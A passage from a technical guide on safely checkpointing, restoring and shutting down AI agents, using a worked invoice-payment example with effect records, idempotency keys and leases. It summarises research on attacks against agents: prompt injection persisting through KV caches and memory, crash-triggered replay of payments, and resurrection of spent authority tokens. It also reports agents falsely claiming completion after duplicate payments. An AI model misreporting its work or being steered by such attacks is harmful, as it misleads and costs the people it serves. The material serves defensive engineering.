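4. Switch the pointer, a small file that names the current checkpoint. The harness writes a new pointer under a temporary name, flushes it and renames it over the old one. On the usual Linux file systems the rename is atomic, so a program that reads the pointer finds either the old checkpoint or the new one and never a mixture. Flushing the directory makes the rename itself survive a power cut.
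5. Keep the previous checkpoint, so that there is something to fall back on if the new one fails its checksum.

The harness flushes the file before switching the pointer because, in the reverse order, a power cut could leave the pointer referring to a partly empty checkpoint. A database transaction can provide the same protection if the whole checkpoint fits in the database.

Inspect follows this principle by writing a small record file last. A checkpoint is valid only once that file is in place, and a resumed run discards any snapshot without one. Crab saves files and processes separately, so it must then pair each newly saved part with the latest matching version of the other. It makes a checkpoint available for recovery only after assembling the pair, and if any step fails, it marks the checkpoint as failed.

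In the example, the harness had completed only part of step 1 for checkpoint 43, so the pointer still refers to checkpoint 42. The controller verifies the checksum of checkpoint 42 and keeps that checkpoint as the last consistent one. It should not try to complete 43 from what is left, because it can't tell which changes the harness hadn't copied.

Operators also need to know when checkpoints fail during normal work. By default, Inspect logs a warning and lets the agent continue, because UK AISI regards checkpoint durability in Inspect as a convenience. If the invoice agent kept working after failed checkpoints, its last usable one could be hours old when the stop order arrived. Inspect also has a strict setting that ends the run after a single failed attempt, which is better suited to an agent that moves money.

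### What to save and what to leave out

A checkpoint should contain what the agent needs to continue and nothing that gives it power to act. The conversation, the instructions, the task list, the working files, the memory and the state of the helpers belong in it, along with the versions of the model and the harness. Other items need more care:

| Item | Save | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The agent's identity and the permissions the task needs | Tokens, keys, passwords and session cookies |
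| Lease | The supplier's record and fencing token 33, for information | Any claim that a restored agent still holds the lease |
| Approvals | A reference to the recorded decision | An approval that the agent could use again |
| External side effects | The position reached in the effect record | The effect record itself, which a restore must not rewind |
| Limits | Money, time and model use so far | A fresh allowance |

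The last row is easy to overlook. If the invoice agent may spend 100,000 euros a day and the checkpoint doesn't include what it has spent, each restore lets it spend another 100,000. Inspect restores the main totals for a run, but not the totals for limits nested inside it.

Secrets are the most dangerous thing to save in a checkpoint because checkpoints outlive the run and people copy them. Inspect's default method encrypts the saved files, but its alternative, which writes a complete archive each time, leaves them unencrypted. Anyone who can read that storage can read a key the agent left in its home directory. E2B lets a customer start several environments from one snapshot, so a token in the snapshot would reach all of them. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) cites earlier work that names two attacks on restored agents, action replay and authority resurrection. In the second, restoring the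 saved state also restores an old permission it contained.

Secrets are much harder to keep out of an operating-system snapshot than out of a list of saved values, because the snapshot copies all of the agent's memory, including any token the harness has loaded. A better design keeps tokens outside the agent's environment, where a forwarding service adds them to each request, so the snapshot doesn't contain them. A key can still get into the conversation if a user pastes it in or a tool prints it, so the harness should also search the conversation for keys before saving it.

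### When a restore is safe

Restoring a checkpoint can be unsafe even if the checkpoint is consistent and its contents were chosen carefully. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out formal conditions for safety. Saving a checkpoint only records the agent's current state, but restoring one changes what the agent does next, as does forking a run into alternatives or merging them again. None of these operations withdraws an authorization or recalls a request.

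In one example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, obtains the school's approval and authorizes payment to supplier R. Then it restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L. The restored state has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay L as well.

An operation is safe only if every run that the software around the agent allows afterwards obeys the policy and can finish. There must also still be a safe way to reach each result the task requires. If the task must keep both suppliers available and the policy rules out supplier R, the software must therefore reject a fork. It may not continue with supplier L alone, even though every remaining call would be permitted, because the school never agreed to lose the other option.

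To check these conditions, the software needs a record that the agent can't change, covering:

- the structure of the task and the results it requires
- which calls refer to the same action
- what it has authorized and how far each call has got
- which rules govern a call that overlaps with the operation.

The link between calls and actions is what protects invoice 18. Let *x* be the original call that pays the invoice and *x′* the call that an agent restored from checkpoint 42 would make. They are different calls, but both refer to the same action *d*:

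*q*(*x*) = *q*(*x′*) = *d*

The software finds *d* in its log and reuses the existing authorization instead of granting a second one. Without the link, it couldn't distinguish a repeated payment from a new invoice for the same 12,400 euros. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with identical calls, actions and authorizations can require opposite verdicts if the links differ.

The proof covers the decision to authorize a request, not whether the bank carried it out. It also assumes that every tool call passes through the trusted software, which must have a finite list of the calls that could follow. That is realistic for an agent that pays invoices in a fixed sequence, but much less so for one that chooses its steps as it goes. Zheng and colleagues checked parts of the theory by machine, but their tests were small, with 2 to 128 possible results, so the logic is better supported than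 its use in a large deployment.

### State left on the model's servers

The software that runs a model usually keeps a KV cache, which stores some of the intermediate calculations for earlier text so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. If the harness returns to an earlier checkpoint but the session keeps its cache, the model continues to work from text that the harness has deleted.

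Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether this can change what an agent does. Their agent had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient. Before the decision, it explored a branch that contained an attacker's address, and the application then discarded the branch. Zhang and Yang compared a session that kept the old cache with one that rebuilt the cache from the remaining conversation. Both sessions received identical text at the decision, which did not include the attacker's address.

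Zhang and Yang ran 63 cases, nine for each of seven openly available models. The agent sent the document to the attacker in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with a rebuilt cache. Two models failed in all nine cases, one failed in six, one failed in a single case, and three never failed. Even when the discarded text only stated a recipient and contained no command, the agent used the wrong recipient in 7 of 21 cases. When they overwrote only the attacker's address in the old branch with neutral text of equal length, all 25 failures disappeared, which rules out the length of the cache as the cause.

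LangGraph's own rollback function did not help. Zhang and Yang confirmed that it had removed the branch from the saved conversation, but across five of the models, the document still went to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases. The function worked as documented, since LangGraph's documentation guarantees nothing about the model's cache. Instructing the model to distrust rejected content reduced the failures to 14 of 45.

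All 63 cases contained planted text, so 25 of 63 is not a failure rate for ordinary rollbacks. The fault also occurs only when a session keeps its cache. Some widely used servers, such as vLLM, are not affected because they reuse calculations only for text in the new request. Zhang and Yang did not test the hidden caches of commercial providers and list their behavior as unknown.

This precaution takes little effort for a stopped agent. The company should end the old session and start a new one from the text in the checkpoint. For providers that hide their caches, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also suggest putting new text at the beginning of the prompt so that no stored calculation matches it.

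### A consistent state can still be a bad one

An agent under an attacker's influence can save a checkpoint that passes every test so far. Suppose invoice 12 contained hidden text claiming that a supplier had changed its bank account, and the agent stored the new account number in its memory. Each later checkpoint, including checkpoint 42, contains both the false number and the message it came from, so all of them are consistent. If checkpoint 29 was the last one the harness saved before the agent read invoice 12, it is the last trustworthy checkpoint.

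Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which something similar happened to a web agent. It read one manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions to memory and later recalled them on other websites. Rolling back the conversation would not have removed them, because the memory is stored separately.

Finding the last trustworthy checkpoint requires a record of what entered the agent's state and when. Shah and Kathrotia built software that writes such a record each time text moves between the agent's conversation, memory, files and tools. In 120 simulated runs with planted faults, the full record led to the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of cases, compared with 48.3% for the record without the links between each piece of text and its source, and 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields of the record, so real incidents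 will be harder to trace, but the gap between the full record and an ordinary tool log is large. The record, the pointer and the checksums all have to be in a store that the agent can't write to, because an agent that could alter a checkpoint could also compute a new checksum for it.

Checkpoint 29 does not contain the false account number, but it also lacks every payment the agent made after it, and the company would have to reconstruct them from the bank's records. The company could instead delete the entry from checkpoint 42 and keep the later work. It would then have to find every trace of the hidden text, including summaries in which the agent no longer mentions where it got the number. Checkpoint 42 is the sensible choice after a planned shutdown with no sign of manipulation, but after an attack checkpoint 29 is safer, provided the bank's records are complete.

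Before anyone repairs or restores anything, the controller should make an untouched copy for the investigation, because restoring changes the evidence. For example, when Inspect resumes a run, it makes the home directory's normal owner the owner of every file in it, including those the agent created with administrator rights. An investigator who examined only the restored files would miss that the agent had used such rights. Inspect also deletes its checkpoints by default after a run completes successfully. Both behaviors are reasonable for test runs, but a company that has stopped an agent over suspicious payments needs the original files and checkpoints.

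The copy should include the older checkpoints, the agent's memory, the logs and the fragments of checkpoint 43. The controller stores it read-only, under an identity that neither the agent nor the people repairing it can use, and records its checksum elsewhere. Because nobody may edit the copy, any secrets in it can't be removed. Encryption and restricted access reduce the risk of a leak, and the company should revoke every credential in the copy.

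Nobody should resume the agent from the fragments of checkpoint 43, but they may contain the payment request for invoice 18, with its amount and idempotency key. Checkpoint 42 doesn't contain the amount or the key, and the company will need both when it asks the bank what happened to the 12,400 euros.

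## Recording external actions whose outcome is unknown

The fragments of checkpoint 43 may not contain the complete payment request for invoice 18, so the company needs an effect record. This is a durable log that gets an entry for each external side effect before the request goes out and an update when the outcome is known. The company should keep this log at the effect gate, outside the agent, where a crash or restore can't change it.

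### What a missing reply can mean

A missing reply can also mean that the bank is still working on the payment. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls this case observation-equivalent to a lost request and a lost reply. In all three cases, the company receives no reply, and a query returns the same answer until the payment becomes visible. A general error message can also leave the outcome unknown, because a server may make the payment and then fail while preparing its reply. Only a specific refusal, such as "insufficient funds", shows that the payment did not happen.

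A stop can interrupt a payment at three moments:

| When the stop comes | Situation at the bank | Payment in the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request is sent | No request | None |
| Between the request and the reply | Paid, refused, still working or never reached | None |
| After the reply, before the harness saves it | Paid or refused | None |

The checkpoint looks the same in every row, so an agent restored from it can't tell which row applies. The last row is easy to overlook because the network worked and the bank answered. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, treats it as a separate case. The benchmark also lists faults that occur while the receiver is carrying out a request, which can leave half a batch done, and faults during a clean-up.

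### How the effect record works

The gate handles each external side effect in four steps:

1. Write the intention. The gate creates an entry with the exact request and an idempotency key, marks it "intended" and flushes it to disk.
2. Mark the entry "sent" and flush again.
3. Release the request to the receiver.
4. Write the outcome. A definite answer makes the entry "confirmed" or "failed". If the time limit passes or a stop ends the wait, the entry becomes "unknown".

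The gate marks the entry "sent" before it releases the request because a crash could happen between the two steps. If it released the request first, a payment already on its way to the bank could still be listed as "intended", and the controller might cancel the entry and pay again. With the order given here, "intended" means that the request never left, and "sent" means that it may have left. A crash between the steps can leave an entry marked "sent" when the request never left. The company then has to make a query, but it doesn't pay twice.

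| State | Meaning | What the controller does after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The gate has not released the request | Cancels it |
| Sent | The request may have left | Waits for the reply, up to a limit |
| Confirmed | The receiver reports that it carried out the request | Keeps the result for any later agent |
| Failed | The request had no effect and can no longer have one | Leaves a new attempt to a person |
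| Unknown | No conclusive answer | Settles the outcome with the receiver |

The payment of invoice 18 has the state "sent" when the stop order arrives at 10:00:00. At 10:00:30, when Kubernetes ends the process, the controller changes it to "unknown". The entry contains what somebody will need to settle it:

| Field | Entry for invoice 18 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exact request | 12,400 euros, the supplier's account number, the reference "invoice 18" | A repeat must match it, and investigators can check it |
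| Idempotency key | A key that the gate created for this payment | Finds the payment at the bank |
| Receiver | The bank's payment service | Shows whom to ask |
| Time | Released at 09:59:58 | Shows how long the request may have been on its way |
| Credential used | The identifier of the token issued at 09:52:00, never the token itself | Connects the payment to the agent's access |
| Reversible | No, the company can only ask for the money back | Shows how urgent the case is |
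| Responsible person | The head of accounts payable | Decides if the bank can't answer |

### Effects that are easy to miss

A reply often confirms less than it appears to. Many receivers answer as soon as they have put a request in a queue, so the entry should stay open until the effect itself has happened or somebody has cancelled it. Four kinds of work need this care:

- A mail server accepts an email and may deliver it minutes later. Until then, an administrator can delete it from the queue.
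- A scheduler confirms that it has created a job, but the job runs next week under the scheduler's own identity. Closing the agent's gate may not stop it.
- A background process keeps working after the call that started it has returned. The entry needs the process's number and machine, and each payment the process makes needs its own entry.
- A helper agent accepts a task and then produces effects of its own. Its entries should name the entry for the original handover, so that the controller can find everything that followed from it.

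The controller can look for omissions by comparing the effect record with the mail server's queue, the scheduler's job list, the running processes and the bank statement. An item that appears in any of these but not in the record must have bypassed the gate.

Queues can also deliver the same request twice. The agent then receives an ordinary success message, with no sign that the receiver has acted twice. In Li's simulations, double delivery led to duplicates in 74% of runs with leading models. Even confirmed payments are therefore worth checking against the bank statement.

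### Settling an unknown outcome

The controller should first ask the receiver, such as the bank handling a payment, because a query changes nothing. If the bank finds the payment, the outcome is known. If it finds nothing, the request may still be on its way, and Li proves that no amount of checking then makes a second payment safe unless the bank guarantees a time limit.

The proof compares two situations in which a payment without a key has timed out. In the first, the request never reaches the bank, so the company can pay the supplier only by resending it, which it does within some time *T*. In the second, the request is stuck in a queue, and the bank carries it out later than *T* + λ, where λ is the delay before a new payment shows up in queries. The company sees the same answers in both situations until it resends the request, so it must resend it in the second as well, and the supplier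 is paid twice, for a total of 24,800 euros.

The company can avoid this if the bank guarantees that a pending request takes effect within a time Δ or not at all. A negative answer is then final from

*t*₀ + Δ + λ

where *t*₀ is the moment the company stopped waiting for the reply. Suppose Δ is 90 seconds and λ is 30 seconds. The company stopped waiting at 10:00:30, so "no such payment" becomes reliable at 10:02:30. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

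Repeating the request with the same idempotency key works without a time limit. If the bank carries out at most one request per key and answers repeats with that request's outcome, the company can repeat the request until it gets an answer. If the delayed original arrives after that, it has no further effect because its key has already been used.

Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs. When an immediate query could reveal the outcome, leading models told to act exactly once produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they did so in 56%. Making every service accept keys reduced the overall rate from 28% to 4%, and every remaining duplicate involved a missing or changed key. *RetryBench* (2026) reports that 432 repeats in Li's study kept the original key after a late request, and none caused a duplicate. The faults were artificial, so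 the percentages don't show how often live agents duplicate actions, but they do show that a better model can't replace a key when the request is still on its way. The agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so its report can't rule one out.

A key prevents duplicates only if the receiver recognizes it. Sah and colleagues repeated requests after lost replies in 12 business tasks, using two small Llama models and 960 trials per method. Blind repetition caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Keys reduced this only to 45% because just three of the 12 services recognized them, though those three produced no duplicates. A local log of requests, with no way to query the receiver, did little better than blind repetition, at 52%. The company can therefore use an effect record to identify which actions to check, but it still has to find out from the receiver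 whether they happened.

Keys also expire. *RetryBench* notes that the payment company Stripe's guarantee depends on how long it keeps a key and on whether the repeated request has the same parameters. An investigation after a shutdown can easily last longer than the key is kept, and the bank would then treat the repeated request as a new payment.

Repeating a request after a stop order can also make a payment that nobody wants any more. If the bank never received the original, the repeat makes the payment, perhaps the one that led somebody to stop the agent. The controller can query the bank without approval, but it should repeat the request only if an authorized person still wants the supplier to be paid. Khan's SoundGate would refuse the repeat as a duplicate, so the controller would have to send it under its own identity.

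If the receiver can't answer, the case goes to the responsible person, along with the entry, the answers so far and the key's expiry date. That person can phone the bank or search the account statement. Sometimes the only options left are to risk paying twice or risk paying late, and a person should make that choice knowingly rather than leave it to a retry setting.

### Sagas, two-phase commit and outboxes

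If a payment has gone through but should not have, the company can compensate for it, which means taking a further action that offsets the first. Garcia-Molina and Salem gave this method its standard form in *Sagas* (1987). They wanted to avoid database transactions that block other users for hours, so they split the work into steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ that each take effect separately. Each step except possibly the last has a compensating action *C*. The system either completes all the steps or, if it has to give up after step *j*, runs

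*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

For invoice 18, the agent might reserve 12,400 euros in the budget, pay the supplier and send a confirmation email. If a person abandons the task after the payment, the company asks for the money back and then releases the reservation. These steps don't fully restore the earlier situation. The supplier may already have shipped goods because the money arrived, and the company can only follow the email with a correction. Li similarly counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice.

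Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that compensation can also fail. For example, a supplier may refuse to return the money. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes compensation in its definition of rollback, but only where a compensating action is available. Each compensating action is a new external side effect and needs its own entry and key. Most importantly for invoice 18, before the company compensates, it has to know that the payment happened. Otherwise it may ask the supplier to return money that never arrived.

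Two-phase commit avoids the need for compensation by making changes to several databases take effect together. A coordinator first sends each database a request to prepare. A database that votes yes saves everything it needs to either commit or cancel, and can no longer decide alone. If all vote yes, the coordinator sends them the instruction to commit. But if the coordinator fails after the vote, a database that hasn't received the decision has an in-doubt transaction. It can't safely commit or cancel, and it keeps its locks in the meantime. An administrator can force a decision by hand, at the risk that another database has done the opposite.

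The company could use two-phase commit between its own invoice register and its accounts. It normally can't include the bank, which won't hold a transaction open while it waits for a customer's coordinator to respond. For invoice 18, the bank may well have already decided the outcome without the company knowing it, so the company can find out by querying the bank.

An outbox is a list of pending external actions that a separate dispatcher sends later. If the agent marks an invoice as "payment ordered" and adds the payment to the outbox in one database transaction, a crash can't leave one change without the other. During a shutdown, the controller can cancel everything the dispatcher has not yet sent. But the dispatcher can crash after sending a payment and before recording that it did, so payments still need idempotency keys. An outbox also doesn't suit actions whose result the agent needs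 for its next step, such as reserving a delivery date before it writes the order.

### When a restored model writes a new key

Cloud providers already recommend idempotency keys for agents. In *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery*, AWS tells developers to make every step safe to repeat before they introduce checkpoints. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (March 2026) object in *ACRFence* that such advice assumes a repeated call will be identical to the original. An ordinary program can resend a saved request, but a language model restored from an earlier checkpoint writes the request again and may change the reference number if it writes that too.

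In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a reference number and makes the transfer, then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank accepts it as a new payment. Bob can repeat the crash to get paid again, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

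Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that detected repeated reference numbers. The agent repeated the transfer in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without a checkpoint. This shows that the restore caused the repeats, but 10 trials with one model can't establish how often they would happen elsewhere. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) reports that another study, Rubicon, found new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. Each result is a good reason to have the gate create the key, as in the effect record above. Rubicon likewise proposes that the software around the model should control each action's identity. *Safe to Resume?* also demonstrates a double payment after a rollback in LangGraph.

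The key must identify the action regardless of how the call is worded, so the gate should derive it from the invoice number and the instalment. If the gate used the full text of the request, a restored agent could change the key by adding a comma to the payment reference. The supplier and the amount alone aren't enough to identify the payment.

Zheng and colleagues also tested authority resurrection, the return of an old permission through a restore. In their scenario, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a malicious employee restores the agent to the moment just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The agent has the token again and no memory of using it. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept a list of used tokens,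 it rejected every attempt. Two attempts are a small sample, but the result follows from what each server checks. They also cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore.

To see whether such problems occur in practice, they collected public reports about 12 agent frameworks:

| Framework | Reports | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
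| LangGraph | 8 or more | Tools run again when a run resumes |
| OpenClaw | 6 | A replayed web message takes effect again |
| Claude Code | 5 | A tool runs again after approval |
| CrewAI | 5 | A team of agents runs twice and resends emails |
| Cursor | 4 | Undo also reverts other agents' work |
| Google ADK | 4 | Rewinding leaves outside systems as they were |
| AutoGen | 3 | The first step runs twice |
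| n8n | 3 | A retry charges a customer again |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 3 | Function calls repeat |
| LiveKit | 2 | Tools run twice when the agent prepares a reply early |
| OpenHands | 1 | Parallel agents repeat code commits |
| Vercel AI | 1 | Tool calls repeat |

None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that an external action happens exactly once. The report counts don't rank the frameworks by safety, because popular frameworks attract more reports and some of the problems, such as Cursor's, have little to do with repeated payments. The survey does show that developers in many separate projects have run into repeated actions.

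The proposed remedy, also called ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and looks at those that express the intention, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible results:

- If the new call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without acting again. This is the replay.
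- If the call differs in substance, ACRFence blocks it, shows the agent the earlier entry and requires an explicit fork, which gives the new course of action its own branch number.
- If the call would reuse spent authority, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

The March paper tests the attacks but not its remedy, ACRFence, so the remedy's accuracy is unknown. The paper states that ACRFence has not yet been implemented, although Wang and colleagues later list it as a prototype. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the small model could misjudge a call or be deceived by an attacker. Two monthly invoices from the same supplier for the same amount would be hard to judge. The replay rule also needs a recorded response to return. Invoice 18 has none, so the company would still have to ask the bank first.

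### Cordon and Planarian

Another system, Cordon, holds back external effects until it has checked the whole task, whereas *Planarian* lets them happen and prepares to undo them.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a task as one transaction. Local changes go into a shadow copy of the files, and external actions go into an outbox. Each outbox entry contains the action's destination, its content, the earlier results it came from, its approval status, an idempotency key and its release status. Before releasing anything, Cordon checks the steps in combination, so it can stop a message that contains a secret from a file the agent read earlier, even if each call looked harmless on its own.

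After a crash, Cordon keeps the status of pending and cancelled actions unchanged. It resends a dispatched action only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete. Otherwise it refers the action for audit or compensation. A person has to review any command that was only partly finished.

Besides taking local snapshots, *Planarian* sends each request to a remote system through a proxy that first makes the request reversible, or refuses it if it can't. For a database change, the proxy saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. To roll back, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

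| | Cordon | *Planarian* |
|---|---|---|
| External action during the task | Waits in the outbox | Takes effect at once |
| What a rollback does | Cancels actions not yet sent | Runs compensating actions |
| Payment of invoice 18 | Possible after the check | Refused, unless someone adds a reliable way to reverse it |
| Main evaluation | Stopped all 45 risky workflows before release | Added 3% to the time of 50 database tasks |
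| Main gap | Actions already released, and tools outside its control | Any remote service other than an SQL database |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the two systems. Chen and colleagues designed the 45 workflows themselves. Defenses modelled on existing products stopped 14 of them before release. In all 15 rollback trials, Cordon left no stray file changes and the task could continue, but the trials didn't test what happens when a reply from an outside service is lost. With every action approved, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26, including the wait for approval.

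*Planarian* would not reliably handle the failure that left invoice 18 stuck, because its proxy records the compensating action only after a request has succeeded. If the database makes a change but the reply is lost, the undo log may lack an entry for it. The evaluation doesn't include this case. *Planarian* also waits for calls in progress before it takes a snapshot, so a bank that never replies could hold up the snapshot.

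Cordon suits the invoice agent better. If the payment had still been in Cordon's outbox at 10:00:00, the controller could have cancelled it, leaving no unknown outcome to resolve. Planarian better suits an agent that must see its own database changes as it works. Wang and colleagues compare these systems and ACRFence, and find that none removes the need to check released actions with the receiver.

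### Asking the bank about invoice 18

In the example, the payment had left the gate before the stop, so the controller has to ask. At 10:00:35, it queries the bank by the key in the effect record, using a credential of its own that permits queries but not payments. What happens next depends on the answer:

| The bank's answer | New state | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Confirmed | The company marks invoice 18 as paid. If the payment was suspicious, it asks the bank to recall the money at once |
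| Refused | Failed | The invoice is unpaid. A new attempt needs a person's decision and a new key |
| Accepted but not yet carried out | Unknown | The controller asks again later, or cancels the payment if the bank allows it and the responsible person agrees |
| No payment with this key, before 10:02:30 | Unknown | The request may still be on its way, so the controller asks again |
| No payment with this key, from 10:02:30 | Failed | The bank's time limit has passed and the invoice is unpaid |
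| A payment with this key but another amount or account | Unknown | Nobody pays until investigators have compared the bank's data with the entry |
| No answer, or no search by key | Unknown | The responsible person checks the account statement and contacts the bank |

If the bank doesn't guarantee a time limit for processing requests, a result of "no payment" is never final, because the request could still arrive. The responsible person can still authorize a repeat with the original key, which results in only one payment even if the first request arrives later. If the bank doesn't support keys either, the person should get the bank to confirm that it has discarded the first request, and only then pay again.

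None of these answers changes checkpoint 42, which still lists invoice 18 as unpaid. Before any agent continues from that checkpoint, the harness must add the recorded outcomes of those of the seven later calls that had external side effects. If the bank has paid invoice 18, the agent moves on to invoice 19. The gate keeps the key for invoice 18 in case the agent tries to pay it anyway.

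## Releasing locks and leases

When the controller asks the bank about invoice 18 at 10:00:35, the agent's lease on the supplier's record has 5 seconds left. A colleague is waiting to correct that supplier's bank details. Making the colleague wait forever would harm the company, but so would letting them edit the record too early, because some of the agent's writes may still be on their way to the database.

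### What agents lock

Agents claim many kinds of resource, and each can go wrong in two opposite ways:

| What the agent claims | If nobody releases it | If someone else gets it too early |
|---|---|---|
| A database row, such as the supplier's record | Colleagues can't correct it | An old write replaces the correction |
| A file in a shared project | Other agents wait | One agent overwrites the other's edits |
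| A deployment slot, the right to install software on a live system | An urgent repair can't go out | Two installations leave a mixture of versions |
| A support ticket | The customer gets no answer | The customer gets two different answers |
| A device, such as a laboratory robot | The device stands idle | A new job starts while the arm is still moving |

The care needed to release a lock depends on what the lock is for. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) distinguishes locks for efficiency from locks for correctness. If an efficiency lock fails, two agents might summarize the same document, and the company pays for an extra model call. A correctness lock stops two programs from changing a supplier's record at once, which may send the next payment to the wrong account. The controller can release an efficiency lock immediately, so the rest of this section is about correctness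 locks.

A lease frees the resource even if its holder has crashed, but it can also expire while the holder is still working. Kleppmann reports that HBase, a distributed database, used to have this fault. A program could pause for longer than its lease lasted, resume without detecting that the lease had expired, and write to a file that another program had taken over.

### How a lease works

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, developed the method for workstations that kept copies of a server's files. While a workstation held a lease on a file, the server needed its approval before letting anyone change the file. The invoice agent's lease is stricter, since it allows only one writer, but the timing works the same way:

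1. The server grants the lease for a fixed term.
2. The holder uses the resource during the term without asking again.
3. If it needs more time, the holder asks the server for a renewal.
4. If somebody else needs the resource, the server can ask the holder to give it up early.
5. If the holder doesn't answer, the server waits until the term has ended and then lets the next user in.

The holder can't safely use the whole term. The term starts when the server grants the lease, but the holder learns of the grant only when the message arrives, and the two clocks may disagree. Gray and Cheriton give the usable term as

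*t*_c = max(0, *t*_s − (*m*_prop + 2*m*_proc) − ε)

where *t*_s is the term on the server, *m*_prop is the time the message spends on the network, *m*_proc is the time each side needs to process it, and ε is the allowance for differences between the clocks. Suppose the message takes 50 milliseconds, each side needs 5 milliseconds to process it, and the clocks may differ by 1 second. For the invoice agent's 60-second lease, this gives

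*t*_c = 60 − (0.05 + 2 × 0.005) − 1 = 58.94 seconds

The lease service granted the last renewal at 09:59:40 and keeps everyone else out until 10:00:40, so the harness must stop relying on the lease at 10:00:39. If the service sends only the length of the term, not its end time, the harness should count from when it sent the renewal request, because the service can't have granted the renewal before then.

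A very short lease can be worse than none. Under this formula, a 1-second lease would have no usable term, but other users would still have to wait.

A server that crashes must still honor the leases it granted earlier. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the server stores only the longest term it has granted, not a list of leases, and blocks all changes for that long after a restart. If the invoice company's lease service restarted at 10:00:15, the colleague would have to wait until 10:01:15.

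Lost messages and crashes therefore cause delays but no conflicting changes, as long as the clocks run at the right speed. If the server's clock runs too fast or the holder's runs too slowly, the lease can expire on the server while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors only make the holder renew earlier than necessary.

### Choosing the length

A short lease frees the resource soon after a failure, but the holder has to renew it more often. Gray and Cheriton measured the effect of lease length on server traffic in the V system, a research operating system, by recording file accesses while a workstation recompiled a program. With no lease, the workstation had to check with the server at every read, and these checks made up 30% of all server traffic. A 10-second lease cut the checks to about 10% of that level. Total traffic fell by 27%, to within 4.5% of what it would have been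 with a lease that never expired.

An agent acts more slowly than a compiler, so it needs longer leases to save the same share of requests to the server. In Gray and Cheriton's model, one request covers 1 + *R t*_c uses on average, where *R* is the number of uses per second. The invoice agent makes one call every 4 seconds, so *R* is 0.25. If every call used the supplier's record, 31% of calls would need a request with a 10-second lease, and 6% with a 60-second lease. These figures are rough because the model assumes that calls arrive at random, but 60 seconds is a sensible choice here.

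Pauses are another reason not to make a lease too short. A model can take more than a minute to answer a difficult request, and if the harness renews the lease only between steps, the lease can expire during the wait. Many programs avoid this by renewing from a separate thread, but that thread can keep renewing for an agent that is stuck or has already stopped. Gray and Cheriton note a milder form of this problem, in which idle workstations renew leases in advance on files they aren't using and delay others that need those files. If the thread stops renewing after a set time without a completed step, such as 15 minutes, the lease can still outlast a slow answer, and the record is eventually freed.

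### Refusing a late write

However long the lease is, the agent can send a write before it expires and the database can receive that write afterward. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which network packets were delayed by about 90 seconds. Checking the lease immediately before each write doesn't prevent this, because the program can pause between the check and the write.

Suppose the agent updated the supplier's record at 09:59:54, four seconds before it sent the payment. The update went through a message queue, which confirmed it at once but got stuck before delivering it. It contains the whole record, including the old bank account number. Fencing tokens keep it out as follows:

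1. The lease service gave the agent token 33 with the lease. Renewals keep the same number, and the agent's update carries it.
2. At 10:00:40 the lease ends. The colleague's program obtains a new one at 10:00:41, with token 34.
3. At 10:00:45 the colleague saves the new account number. In the same transaction, the database stores 34 as the highest token it has accepted for this record.
4. At 10:00:52 the queue delivers the agent's update. The database compares 33 with 34 and refuses it.

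Without the comparison, the old account number would replace the correction, and the next payment would go to the wrong account.

The token numbers have to rise with each new holder. If they were random, a database couldn't distinguish a newer holder's first write from the first write of an old holder that had been paused.

A commenter on Kleppmann's post pointed out a gap in this scheme. Suppose the late update arrives at 10:00:43, after the colleague has read the record but before the colleague saves anything. The database has received no token above 33, so it accepts the update. Two seconds later the colleague overwrites the update without having seen it. Kleppmann agreed that this looks risky and thought it would be safe for some kinds of write but not others. The gap can be closed if the database receives the new token before the new holder reads the record.

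### The dispute over Redlock

In February 2016, there was a public dispute over how far a program can trust a lease without such a check. It concerned Redlock, a locking algorithm for Redis, an in-memory database that many companies also use for locks. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, had proposed Redlock because an ordinary Redis lock can fail when a backup server takes over. If the main server grants a lock and crashes before copying it to the backup, the backup will grant the same lock again. Redlock uses several independent servers, typically five. A program requests the lock from all of them and holds it if a majority grant it before too much time has passed.

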